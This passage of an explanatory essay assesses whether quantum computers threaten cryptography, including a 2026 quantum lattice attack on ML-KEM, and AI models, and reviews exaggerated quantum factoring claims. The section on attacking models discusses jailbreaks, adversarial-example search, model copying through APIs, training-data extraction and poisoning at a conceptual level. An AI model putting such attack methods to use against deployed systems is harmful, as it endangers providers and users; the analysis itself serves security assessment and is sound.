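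A larger speedup makes the break-even time much shorter. If the ordinary computer had to run the routine M⁴ times, the formula would give a break-even time against 3,000 processors of about 20 seconds for the 100-gate routine and about 40 minutes for simulated annealing. Babbush and colleagues therefore recommend looking for speedups of this size. But Grover cites a proof that rules out such speedups for a search with no structure to exploit.

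*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) calculates how complicated the routine can be if a quantum computer must beat a classical one within a million seconds, or about twelve days. It compares a hypothetical quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits to one special-purpose chip with as many transistors as the NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip. With a quadratic speedup, the routine can contain at most 68 elementary logical operations, while AES needs tens of thousands. With a cubic speedup, the limit would be 12.5 million.

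Loading data is a separate obstacle. The imagined quantum computer takes in data 10,000 times more slowly than the chip, so Hoefler and colleagues expect ordinary computers to remain faster at searching databases. Grover's original example, a phone directory search, has this problem because reading in a million names already takes the work the algorithm was supposed to avoid. An AES key search doesn't, because the attacker loads only a small sample of encrypted data with known contents and the machine computes everything else. Shor's algorithm also avoids the problem, since its input is one long number. Hoefler and colleagues think quantum computers will be most useful for problems with little data and an exponential speedup, such as those Shor's algorithm solves.

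They say their conclusions would hold even if quantum hardware improved by several orders of magnitude. That may be too strong. In their formula, the allowance grows with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so a machine about 20 times faster than the one they imagined could beat a single chip at an AES-sized routine. But a single chip is a very weak comparison. To beat 10,000 chips, the quantum computer would have to be about 2,000 times faster than the one they imagined.

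*Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) applied a quadratic speedup to a calculation that banks use to price the risk of a counterparty's default. Improved circuits made its estimates less pessimistic than those of Babbush and colleagues, but it still concluded that a modest early quantum computer was unlikely to offer an advantage.

More recent work hasn't overturned any of this. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, warns that the overhead of running a quantum computer may confine any advantage to problems much larger than those of practical interest. Ordinary methods also keep improving. In one case the report describes, a quantum simulation of a magnetic material beat brute-force calculation, but other researchers then reproduced the results on ordinary computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

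*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts broad practical advantage, including in cryptography, from machines that can perform 10^9 to 10^12 quantum operations. A Grover search for one AES-128 key needs far more operations, because it takes more than 10^19 rounds of hundreds of operations each.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

The lattice attack that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 is an important result even though, unlike Grover's algorithm, it doesn't reduce the number of steps at any size in use.

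Otto reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that unreleased Claude models found the attack. Anthropic released four papers on lattices, none of which concerns RSA (Cornelißen, *KI und Kryptografie*, 2026). The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its target is narrower than that of Yilei Chen's 2024 quantum algorithm, which would have threatened unstructured lattices as well. Chen's algorithm turned out to have a bug that he did not know how to fix (*A quick post on Chen's algorithm*, 2024).

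These problems are versions of "learning with errors". Someone chooses secret numbers and publishes many equations involving them, each with a small error added. Anyone could recover the secret with school algebra if the equations were exact, but the errors turn the task into a nearest-point problem on a lattice.

In the unstructured version, all the coefficients in the equations are random, so 512 equations with 512 unknowns have 262,144 independent coefficients. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the key-exchange standard, gets by with 1,024. It divides the table of coefficients into four square blocks, each 256 numbers wide. The first row of a block determines all the others, because each row is the previous one shifted along by one place. (The number that drops off the end returns at the beginning with its sign changed.)

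The width of a block is called the degree, n, and the number of blocks side by side is the rank, k. All three versions of ML-KEM keep n at 256, with ranks of 2, 3 and 4, so engineers can write fast code for one block size and reuse it at every security level. ML-DSA follows the same approach.

CIRG, the group of cryptographers that assessed the papers, gives the attack's running time as n^(poly(k) log n), omitting less important factors, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k, such as k³. For a fixed rank k, the running time is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only as the logarithm of n. In a polynomial such as n³, the exponent is constant.

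A rough calculation shows why cryptographers took notice. If c stands for poly(k) together with any constant in the exponent, and logarithms are to base 2, the running time is 2^(c·(log n)²). For n = 256, log n is 8, so the attack takes about 2^(64c) operations. Doubling n to 512 raises the exponent to 81c, an increase of about a quarter, whereas in an exponential-time attack it would double the exponent. Designers who enlarged the blocks to make these systems safer would therefore gain much less security against quantum computers than they expected.

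But ML-KEM and ML-DSA get their extra security by raising k, the parameter with which the attack scales worst. The computation the attack needs rises very steeply with k because poly(k) is part of the exponent.

CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to succeed. In the rough formula above, c would have to be more than about 16. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical of the older attacks essentially ignore the block structure.

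These figures count somewhat different things, but the differences between them are so large that it hardly matters:

| Attack or machine | Approximate size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key (Valsorda) | 2^26 | Gates |
| Machines expected to bring broad practical advantage (*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*) | 2^30 to 2^40 | Quantum operations |
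| Grover's algorithm on AES-128, one machine | 2^64 | Rounds, each of which computes AES |
| Grover's algorithm on AES-128 within ten years (Valsorda) | 2^104.5 | Logical qubits multiplied by time steps |
| Anthropic's attack on ML-KEM-512 (CIRG) | Far more than 2^1000 | Quantum operations |

FN-DSA, another lattice-based signature scheme that NIST has selected, is a partial exception because it gets its extra security from larger blocks. Its two versions have degrees of 512 and 1,024. Ryan includes it among the schemes whose strength cryptographers should reassess, but says these degrees are also much too small for the attack to be an improvement.

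CIRG reports some reassuring findings from Anthropic, which found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. But CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which again describes a growth rate.

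### No practical effect, but less confidence

Many cryptographers say that nothing has changed in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT does not expect the work to threaten today's encryption. Ryan advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is more dangerous than the attack. CIRG recommends continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break older systems such as RSA with far fewer resources than Anthropic's algorithm needs.

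The case for worrying is about the long term. Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer in Constantin's headline, considers the result very significant. Anthropic told Reuters that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, goes further in *Now It Can Be Told*. He writes that the structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and that researchers very often improve the constants that make such an algorithm impractical.

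In 2022 he had asked people why they didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The usual answer is efficiency. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative, has public keys of about 9,600 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512. Keys that large are inconvenient for a busy web server, but manageable.

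Aaronson wrote this before he saw the paper. In a later update, which Tsai quotes, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

These views are compatible. Kalai and Ryan are discussing the resources needed to attack the systems people use, while Anthropic and Aaronson are discussing the reasons to believe those systems will stay secure. Those reasons are mostly years of failed attacks. Cryptographers now have a quantum algorithm that makes some progress by exploiting the extra structure, which is a good reason to be less confident, even though the algorithm itself is useless against ML-KEM.

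How much less work an attack could take depends on which part of that work researchers might be able to reduce. With Grover's attack on AES-128, almost all the work is in the search itself, which nobody can shorten without finding a weakness in AES. Valsorda calculates that the size of the AES circuit, the only part left to optimise, accounts for about 17 of the 104.5 bits. A decade of research has cut the original estimate by 7.5 bits. With the lattice attack, the work comes mostly from poly(k) and the constants, and the first outside cryptographers to learn of them had known about them for only two weeks when CIRG published its assessment.

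CIRG expects improvements in the near future, but they would have to be drastic to matter. In the rough formula, with n fixed at 256, c would have to fall from more than 16 to about 2 just to match the 2^128 steps needed to try every AES-128 key, and below 1 to bring the attack within 10^12 operations. Minor optimisation is very unlikely to achieve that. It would probably take a new way of handling the rank, which nobody has shown to be impossible. A proof that the number of operations must rise steeply with k would reassure defenders who rely on ML-KEM more than any estimate for the current version of the attack.

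## Whether new hardware would help attack the model itself

People also claim that quantum computers will make attacks on AI models themselves much stronger. These attacks include getting a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, which breaking cryptography would not do. The usual reasoning is that fooling a model is a search problem, copying one is a machine-learning problem, and quantum computers are good at both.

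Hardly anyone has directly studied whether new hardware would help attack an AI model. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on models that run on quantum computers. It treats quantum attacks on ordinary models as a separate field, which it dates to 2024 and leaves out because there is so little research. An analyst therefore has to work mostly from what limits attackers today and what quantum algorithms need to run.

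### Searching for inputs that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is wording that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards. Finding either one means searching a vast number of possible inputs, a task Grover's algorithm seems suited to.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, then make the changes that help most. About a hundred repetitions may be enough, whereas trying inputs at random could take impractically long. An attacker who has only an API can't do this calculation and has to send inputs and look at the answers. This attacker is limited by the number of queries and by how long the provider tolerates an account that keeps sending suspicious requests.

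A quantum computer doesn't get around those limits. In every round, Grover's algorithm has to evaluate the model on all the candidate inputs in superposition. *Technical Report* (2024), which considers Grover's algorithm for checking computer networks, explains that the quantum computer must in practice run the function itself as a known procedure, although textbooks often describe it as a black box. An API takes one string of text and returns an answer. If an attacker could send it a superposition of prompts, the ordinary server would in effect measure it, leaving one prompt at random.

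*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a quantum query out of ordinary answers, developed for a different purpose, but an attack using it would need more answers than trying every prompt. A single query over N candidates takes at least about N answers, and Q queries take about N × Q², which Zhao and colleagues prove is the best possible growth rate. A Grover search needs about √N queries, so it would use about N² answers from the API, compared with N for trying every prompt.

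The attacker therefore needs a copy of the model that runs inside the quantum computer. This is possible in principle. In the Google review *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) point out that any ordinary neural network can be converted into a sequence of reversible operations, which a quantum computer can carry out, but that this would take far too many resources without error correction.

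Even with error correction, a quantum computer would run a language model very slowly. A small model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications to produce one fragment of a word. If each multiplication takes 100 Toffoli gates, and each gate takes the 170 microseconds that Babbush and colleagues estimated, doing the multiplications one after another would take more than six months. Doing a thousand at a time would cut this to about five hours but would require many more qubits. A GPU does the same calculation in a small fraction of a second. Grover's algorithm would also have to repeat the whole calculation on the quantum computer in every round.

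*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that superconducting quantum computers do about 10^13 times less work than GPUs for the same money. Slower gates account for a factor of 1,000, error correction for another 100, and the GPUs' parallelism for the remaining 10^8. A quadratic speedup, which cuts a search over N candidates to about √N rounds, makes up for this only when N is at least 10^26. Such a search would take 10^13 rounds, or more than 300,000 years even if the quantum computer could evaluate the model once a second.

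The answer depends heavily on how much slower each check is assumed to be on a quantum computer. *Technical Report* gives an example in which an ordinary computer takes 10 milliseconds to check each of 2^32 inputs, or nearly 500 days for all of them. If the quantum computer takes one second per check, 100 times as long, Grover's algorithm still finishes in about 18 hours. But with the slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the quantum search would take about 150 million times as long as the ordinary one.

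Chatbots add another difficulty because they usually choose their words partly at random. Gundlach and colleagues note that Grover's algorithm easily fails when the function it searches gives inconsistent answers. An attacker with a private copy of the model could fix the random choices in advance. But that attacker could also calculate which changes to the input help most, or retrain the model to stop refusing, both on ordinary chips. The copy doesn't have to be exact. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds an adversarial example on one model and uses it on another.

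### Copying a model, recovering its data and poisoning it

An attacker can copy a model through its API by sending it a great many questions and training an imitation on the answers. The attack is limited by how many answers the attacker can get, because they cost money and the provider can cap the number each customer receives. This is why RAND's example of an attacker resetting the query counter matters. A faster computer wouldn't get the attacker more answers. It could make training the imitation cheaper, but only if quantum computers turn out to be good at training.

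Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can try to get them to repeat it. The main limit is what the model has retained, since no computer can recover a record that left no trace in the weights. The attacker also has to recognise a genuine record. An AES key is easy to test, but someone searching for a patient's medical notes may have only the model's confidence to go on, which can also be high for plausible notes about a patient who doesn't exist. Grover's algorithm can't find the genuine record without a reliable way to test for it.

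The limit on poisoning is usually access to the training data. Dahme's attack on the vehicle classifier changed only 48 labels and needed no clever calculation. A more careful attacker might search for the few examples that would do the most damage, which can take a lot of computation because testing each choice properly means training a model on it. A Grover search would have to carry out the entire training run inside the quantum computer in every round. The attacker would still have to get the chosen examples into the training data.

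### The argument for an exponential speedup

Faster training would help with copying and with the more elaborate kinds of poisoning. The argument that quantum computers will provide it goes roughly like this:

1. Machine learning consists largely of linear algebra on huge tables of numbers.
2. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, so 30 qubits can represent about a billion numbers.
3. A quantum algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd introduced in 2008 solves systems of linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of their size, or a power of it.
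4. Quantum computers will therefore do machine learning exponentially faster.

The first premise is true, and the next two are true under certain conditions, which Aaronson set out in a 2015 essay, *Read the fine print*. The data must get into the quantum state quickly. The machine must apply the table of coefficients efficiently, which usually requires that most of the entries be zero or that the table have some other convenient structure. Tiny errors in the data must not produce large errors in the solution. Finally, the user must need only a summary of the solution, because it comes out as a quantum state, and reading every number in it takes about as many runs as there are numbers.

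Loading the data may be the hardest condition to meet. As with Grover's phone directory, reading in all the data can take as much work as the algorithm was supposed to save. Many proposals assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many stored numbers in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 survey, co-written by Jaques, and warn that a fault-tolerant QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or infeasible. Zhao and colleagues add that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem alone.

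The condition on output is a particular problem for a thief, who wants a full set of weights to run on ordinary chips. Gundlach and colleagues discuss one proposal for training neural networks exponentially faster on a quantum computer. As far as they know, it never produces usable weights. It only gives the answers the trained network would give, so the thief would need the quantum computer for every question.

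### Tang's classical algorithm

For a while, one quantum algorithm, published by Kerenidis and Prakash in 2016, seemed to satisfy all of Aaronson's conditions. It recommended products to customers based on a large table of their preferences. It included a data structure for loading the table and was exponentially faster than any classical method then known.

*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) shows that an ordinary computer can nearly match the quantum algorithm. Tang had been trying to prove that none could. The data structure used to prepare the quantum states also lets an ordinary computer pick entries of the table at random, with a probability proportional to the square of each entry, which is what measuring the quantum state would do. A fairly small sample is enough to approximate the table and make equally good recommendations. As with the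 quantum algorithm, the running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) attributes the exponential advantage to assumptions about the input. Tang proposed that, for a fair comparison, anyone who assumes a quantum computer receives its data already prepared should let the ordinary computer sample from the same data. Researchers have since "dequantized" several other algorithms in this way, including ones for solving linear equations and for finding the main patterns in a dataset. In work on adversarial attacks, Casares and Martin-Delgado designed a quantum method to help make models robust, described in *A quantum active learning algorithm for sampling against adversarial attacks* (2019). They claimed an exponential speedup if QRAM is available, but acknowledge that dequantization may reduce it to a polynomial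 one.

A polynomial gap can still be enormous. The running time Tang proved grows roughly as the twelfth power of the number of underlying patterns in the table, so ten patterns give a factor of a trillion. Tang expected others to do much better, and they did. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) now proves a limit on that improvement. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, discovered the proof's central result. If a table contains about r important patterns, the quantum algorithm needs about √r lookups, while an ordinary algorithm needs about r² in the worst case, even with Tang's kind of sampling.

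That is a fourth-power speedup, the size that Babbush and colleagues considered promising, but the comparison doesn't count the work of building the data structure. The tables in the proof have about r rows and r columns, so with a million patterns, a table has about a trillion entries. The quantum computer makes about a thousand lookups, while the ordinary one may have to read much of the table. But somebody first has to load all trillion entries for the quantum computer. The speedup is therefore useful only if the same table is reused for a great many calculations and a working QRAM exists to hold it.

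### Saving memory instead of time

Zhao and colleagues do without QRAM. Their quantum computer receives training examples one at a time, uses each to rotate its quantum state slightly, and then discards the example. Over many examples, the rotations add up to the quantum query that the algorithm needs. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can sort data into categories this way, or find the main pattern in it, while an ordinary machine using the same stream would need exponentially more memory. The proof doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard, so no algorithm that people or AI systems discover will overturn it.

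They tested the idea by simulation on ordinary computers, using film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched the accuracy of conventional methods that stored between ten thousand and a million times as many numbers. (The simulations did not run the full quantum circuits. Zhao and colleagues predicted their performance from mathematical guarantees.)

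Those large ratios involve small amounts of memory. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which a phone can hold. The ratio grows with the amount of data, so the saving might matter one day for a particle collider. But attackers are rarely short of memory, and the method doesn't save them time. The quantum computer still has to take in every example, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory would take about as long and might be faster in practice. Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Zhao paper, say that slow data loading may remain a barrier.

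Quantum models that are easy to train are often easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, which makes the quantum computer unnecessary. But in 2025, Huang and colleagues found a family of models that a quantum computer can train efficiently and an ordinary one can't imitate, and they demonstrated it experimentally. Tomašev and colleagues, who describe this result in their review, say a substantial gap to practical applications remains.

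None of this would make it faster to train an imitation of a modern chatbot. Gundlach and colleagues surveyed the proposals for deep learning and concluded that quantum computers would need a breakthrough to have a meaningful effect in the next decade or two. Their forecast assumes that the running times of the known algorithms won't improve, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now that AI models are finding proofs and algorithms. A new algorithm would still have to deal with data loading as well as arithmetic. Defenders could use it too. *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (2026) proposes a quantum method for training robust models, and *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) proposes one for certifying that a network is robust.

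### Attacks on quantum models

A search for "quantum adversarial machine learning" turns up many alarming results, nearly all of them about models that run on quantum computers. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an early paper with the same title as the 2026 survey, showed that small changes to the input can fool quantum classifiers just as they fool ordinary ones. *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022) moved the subject from theory to experiments on quantum hardware.

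In July 2026, Brügmann, Herr and colleagues published a more elaborate attack in *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*. It assumes that the attacker shares a quantum computer with the victim through a cloud service. The team included staff from BSI and from Alpine Quantum Technologies, which supplied the trapped-ion machine. The target was a tiny classifier with four qubits and 96 adjustable parameters, which sorted simple images into four shapes.

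| Stage of the attack | Where it ran | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the model's structure from its power use | Simulation | 24 candidate circuits | Found the right one |
| Altering the input images | Simulation | 1,000 images | Changed the model's answer for 840 |
| Altering the input images, with tighter limits on the changes | Trapped-ion machine | 50 images | Accuracy fell from 64% to 56% |
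| Disturbing the model's qubits from neighbouring ones | Trapped-ion machine | The same 50 images | Accuracy rose from 64% to 68% |

The last stage, which is the new one, exploits the lasers that control the ions. A little of the light meant for one ion falls on the next, and Brügmann and colleagues estimated that about 1% of a rotation leaks across. To turn one of the victim's qubits by a chosen angle, the attacker therefore has to turn the qubit on each side by 50 times that angle, at exactly the right moment.

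On the real machine, this did not lower the model's accuracy. The experiment used only images that the simulated model had classified correctly and that the simulated attack had made it misclassify, so accuracy would have fallen from 100% to zero if the hardware had behaved like the simulation. The machine classified 32 of the 50 untouched images correctly, 28 of the altered ones, and 34 when the attacker disturbed the qubits. Differences of four and two images could easily be chance. On the untouched images, the machine's departure from the simulation was about twice as large as the effect of altering the images.

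Brügmann and colleagues nonetheless regard the disturbance as successful, because it produced outputs slightly closer to those for the altered images (an average difference of 0.124) than to those for the untouched ones (0.127). Such a small gap is very weak evidence.

Brügmann and colleagues report that, in simulation, altering the images cut accuracy from 92.4% to 1.07%. The second figure appears to cover only the 840 images on which the attack worked, since 9 correct answers out of 840 is 1.07%. Their other figures suggest that accuracy over all 1,000 images would have been around 10%, which is still a large drop.

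Noise seems to protect quantum models to some extent. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) found that quantum networks on real hardware resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary networks did, and attributed this to noise in the machine. This protection has a serious drawback if the model also gets a third of the unaltered images wrong, as it did in the trapped-ion experiment.

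The attacker in these studies usually has implausible advantages. Brügmann and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's model, and they simulated the power measurements because they had no real ones. A cloud provider could prevent the attack on neighbouring qubits by not letting two customers use a processor at once. Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the trapped-ion experiment, write in *Entangled Threats* (2025) that research on quantum models often neglects threat modeling. Razavi-Far and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that many studies rely on only one or a few runs, even though quantum hardware gives different results each time.

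This work may become useful if companies start to rely on quantum models, but stray laser light doesn't threaten models that run on GPUs.

### Analog, photonic and neuromorphic chips

Analog, photonic (optical) and neuromorphic chips could make a neural network's basic operations cheaper or less power-hungry. An attacker would gain by a constant factor, whatever the size of the problem. For example, if a chip cut the cost of each operation by a factor of 100, the attacker could run 100 times as many operations for the same money.

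In a search for an AES-128 key, a factor of 100 offsets less than 7 of the key's 128 bits. It could matter more in an attack on a model, because models have no comparable margin of safety. The new chip would cut the price of an attack that needs $1 million of computation to $10,000, which many more people can afford. But cheaper GPUs and better algorithms have the same effect. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, better algorithms alone cut training costs by a factor of 100 in about four and a half years.

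Defenders can buy the same chips and could use them to train models on more adversarial examples or to run a second model that checks every request. An attacker with only API access gains the least, since the provider still controls how many queries it answers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that optical or neuromorphic chips might replace GPUs if GPUs stop improving. Quantum computers would then have to outperform a faster competitor.

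## What counts as a demonstrated attack

Calculations like these can show that an attack is out of reach. But people who announce a new attack usually offer other evidence, such as a proof or an experiment on a small example. This table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What an analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A headline or press release without details | Somebody should look for the evidence |
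| Heuristic argument | A paper whose key steps nobody else has checked | Experts should read it, and plans can stay as they are |
| Checked proof | The proof that Shor's algorithm runs in polynomial time | The work grows at the stated rate, though keys in use may still be safe |
| Costed estimate | CIRG's estimate for Anthropic's lattice attack | The attack needs a machine of a certain size, if the assumptions hold |
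| Toy demonstration | Factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm | The method works at that size |
| Demonstration that scales | Factoring records on ordinary computers, which rose from 512 bits in 1999 to 829 bits in 2020 | Larger keys will probably fall at a roughly predictable rate, so it is time to set a deadline |
| Break at deployed size | The fake certificate authority that researchers created in 2008 using weaknesses in MD5 | The algorithm is unsafe and needs replacing now |
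| Use by real attackers | The Flame malware | Some systems may already be compromised, so replacing the algorithm isn't enough |

Even a long, detailed proof counts as a heuristic argument until other people have checked it. A toy demonstration means little without a proof or an estimate behind it, because almost any method, including guessing, can factor a small number. A break at deployed size needs neither, because anyone who publishes the factors of someone else's 2,048-bit RSA key has broken it, even if nobody understands the method.

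Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, set two useful requirements. They had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic designs, which produced a great many ideas and few real attacks. Each result had to come with an exact witness, meaning data that anyone can check, such as two different messages with the same hash. It also needed a discriminating control, a comparison that would come out differently if the attack didn't really work. (The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are hard to place in the table, because the companies have kept the evidence secret.)

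### Circuits that already know the answer

A group at IBM ran Shor's algorithm in 2001 and factored 15. Another group reported factoring 21 in 2012. Both used a compiled circuit, which the designer simplifies using the factors already known.

Someone who already knows the factors can start Shor's algorithm from a number whose powers repeat almost immediately. For 15, one such number is 11. Its square, 121, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so the remainders of its powers alternate between 11 and 1. The numbers on either side of 11 are 10, which shares the factor 5 with 15, and 12, which shares the factor 3.

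Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013) showed in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* that such a number exists for every product of two different odd primes, and that it is easy to calculate from the primes. Using it shrinks the circuit to two qubits and a single gate connecting them, however large the product. Measuring the first qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, and the second is not measured.

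Smolin and colleagues replaced the quantum computer with a coin. They factored 15 with ten tosses of a quarter, a 768-bit RSA number with 20 tosses of a penny, and a 20,000-bit number with another 20 tosses. A genuine run of Shor's algorithm on the 768-bit number would need 1,154 qubits, even with the method they cite that uses the fewest.

All three worked at IBM, and they wrote that every factoring experiment up to then had benefited from this trick to some degree. They still thought the experiments were useful tests of how well people can control a few qubits. But they argued that the measure of a factoring experiment should be the length of the period it finds, because the size of the number is meaningless if the designer chose the period in advance.

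### Numbers chosen to be easy

Another way to set a factoring record is to choose a number whose factors are close together. In the serious introduction to an April Fool's post, *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer*, Gidney (2020) says researchers began inventing such tricks because the hardware wasn't improving fast enough.

Fermat found a quick way to factor these numbers in the seventeenth century. Take the square root of N, round it up to a whole number x, and see whether x² − N is itself a perfect square, d². If it is, the factors are x − d and x + d. Otherwise, add 1 to x and try again. For two large random primes this would take far too long to be practical, but it works on the first attempt for each of these numbers from quantum factoring papers:

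| Number | Year | x | x² − N | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 2012 | 12 | 1 | 11 × 13 |
| 56,153 | 2014 | 237 | 16 | 233 × 241 |
| 4,088,459 | 2018 | 2,022 | 25 | 2,017 × 2,027 |
| 1,099,551,473,989 | 2019 | 1,048,595 | 36 | 1,048,589 × 1,048,601 |
| 113,569 | 2026 | 337 | 0 | 337 × 337 |

The same trick explains some alarming news reports from October 2024, which said that Chinese researchers had used a quantum annealer made by D-Wave to break "military-grade" encryption. Chao Wang and colleagues had written two papers on factoring with the annealer. In one, they factored a 22-bit number, which takes at most about 300 divisions by hand. In the other, they factored ten numbers of 2,048 bits, the length of a real RSA key, but the two primes in each were only 2 or 6 apart. The US standard for generating 2,048-bit RSA keys requires the primes to differ by more than 2^924.

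The paper stated the size of the 22-bit number. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) showed the weakness of the other result about five months after the headlines. The primes in that result were either 2 or 6 apart. If two primes are 2 apart, adding 1 to their product gives a perfect square, and if they are 6 apart, adding 9 does, so a program only has to find out which case applies. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote one for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. It factored all ten numbers, and a real VIC-20 would have needed about 16.5 seconds for each.

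The full title of their paper also mentions an abacus and a dog. The abacus divided 15 and 21 by 3. The dog, Scribble, barked three times, which gives a factor of both. (He then barked five times to factor 35, which a quantum computer had failed to do in 2019.) The joke has a serious basis, since Gutmann and Neuhaus could find no quantum factorisation that had avoided both specially chosen numbers and heavy preparation on an ordinary computer. They proposed five criteria for future claims:

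- The two prime factors are each 64 or 128 bits long.
- The factors are far apart, and each is a random mixture of roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.
- Nobody uses an ordinary computer to turn the number into a different, easier problem first.
- The experimenters don't know the factors. A third party generates them, multiplies them and throws them away.
- The experiment succeeds on ten different numbers.

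A Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer, could factor numbers this size. Meeting the criteria would therefore show that a quantum computer can really factor, but not that it factors better than an ordinary computer.

The most recent entry in the table of easy numbers is far from a demonstrated attack. In *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits*, Zhang, Tan and Yu (2026) tuned a single superconducting circuit to give a signal when two candidate numbers multiply to N, the number being factored, and then tried candidates pair by pair. The range they describe for 113,569 contains about 19 million pairs. Trial division needs at most 68 steps, one for each prime up to 337, and taking the square root needs only one, because 113,569 is 337 squared.

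Their method also gets harder very quickly as the numbers grow. Each candidate corresponds to a microwave setting, and the gap between neighbouring settings is inversely proportional to √N. For 113,569, the gap was about 15 kilohertz, smaller than the equipment's error of roughly 50 kilohertz, so several wrong pairs also gave signals and an ordinary computer had to check them. For a 2,048-bit key, the gap would be more than 10^300 times smaller. Other analog designs have failed because they needed the same exponentially fine precision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how the method scales or whether it has any advantage over ordinary factoring.

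### Why the honest record is still 15

Gidney, who designs quantum algorithms at Google, accepts in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025) that 15 is the largest number that a quantum computer has legitimately factored, and he dismisses the claims to have factored 21. He argues that the record is stuck because factoring 21 is vastly harder than factoring 15. His argument is the best reply to people who conclude from the record that quantum computers have hardly improved since 2001.

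Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is a series of multiplications, each of which the computer must both do and not do in superposition. When the algorithm factors 15 starting from the number 2, the multipliers are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, so six of the eight steps can be skipped. The first step takes almost no work because its input is always 1. The remaining step, multiplication by 4, only requires rearranging the bits, because the algorithm works with remainders after division by 15.

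For 21, the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16 and 4. None of them is 1, and multiplying by 4 or 16 is not a simple rearrangement. Each of those multiplications takes 41 Toffoli gates in Gidney's best circuit. The whole circuit has 2,405 gates that entangle two qubits, about 115 times as many as the 21 in the circuit that factored 15. Gidney also spent more effort on optimising it than would be realistic for large numbers.

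Running a hundred times as many gates requires error rates about a hundred times lower. Error correction is the most plausible way to achieve that, but it could easily require a hundred times as many qubits. The factoring record will not improve until engineers have nearly finished building those qubits and reducing their errors. Gidney therefore recommends watching error correction instead, for example whether errors fall as engineers spread each logical qubit over more physical ones.

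Even the 2001 record is slightly doubtful. The IBM group used nuclear magnetic resonance, which manipulates molecules in a liquid, and physicists still argue about whether such devices were properly quantum. Gidney's alternative is a 2015 trapped-ion experiment that actually did the multiplications. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) also describes a demonstration that factored 15 without relying on knowing the factors. Researchers were still using 15 in June 2026, when *From Period Finding to Lattice Sampling* (2026) compared Shor's algorithm with Regev's on real machines.

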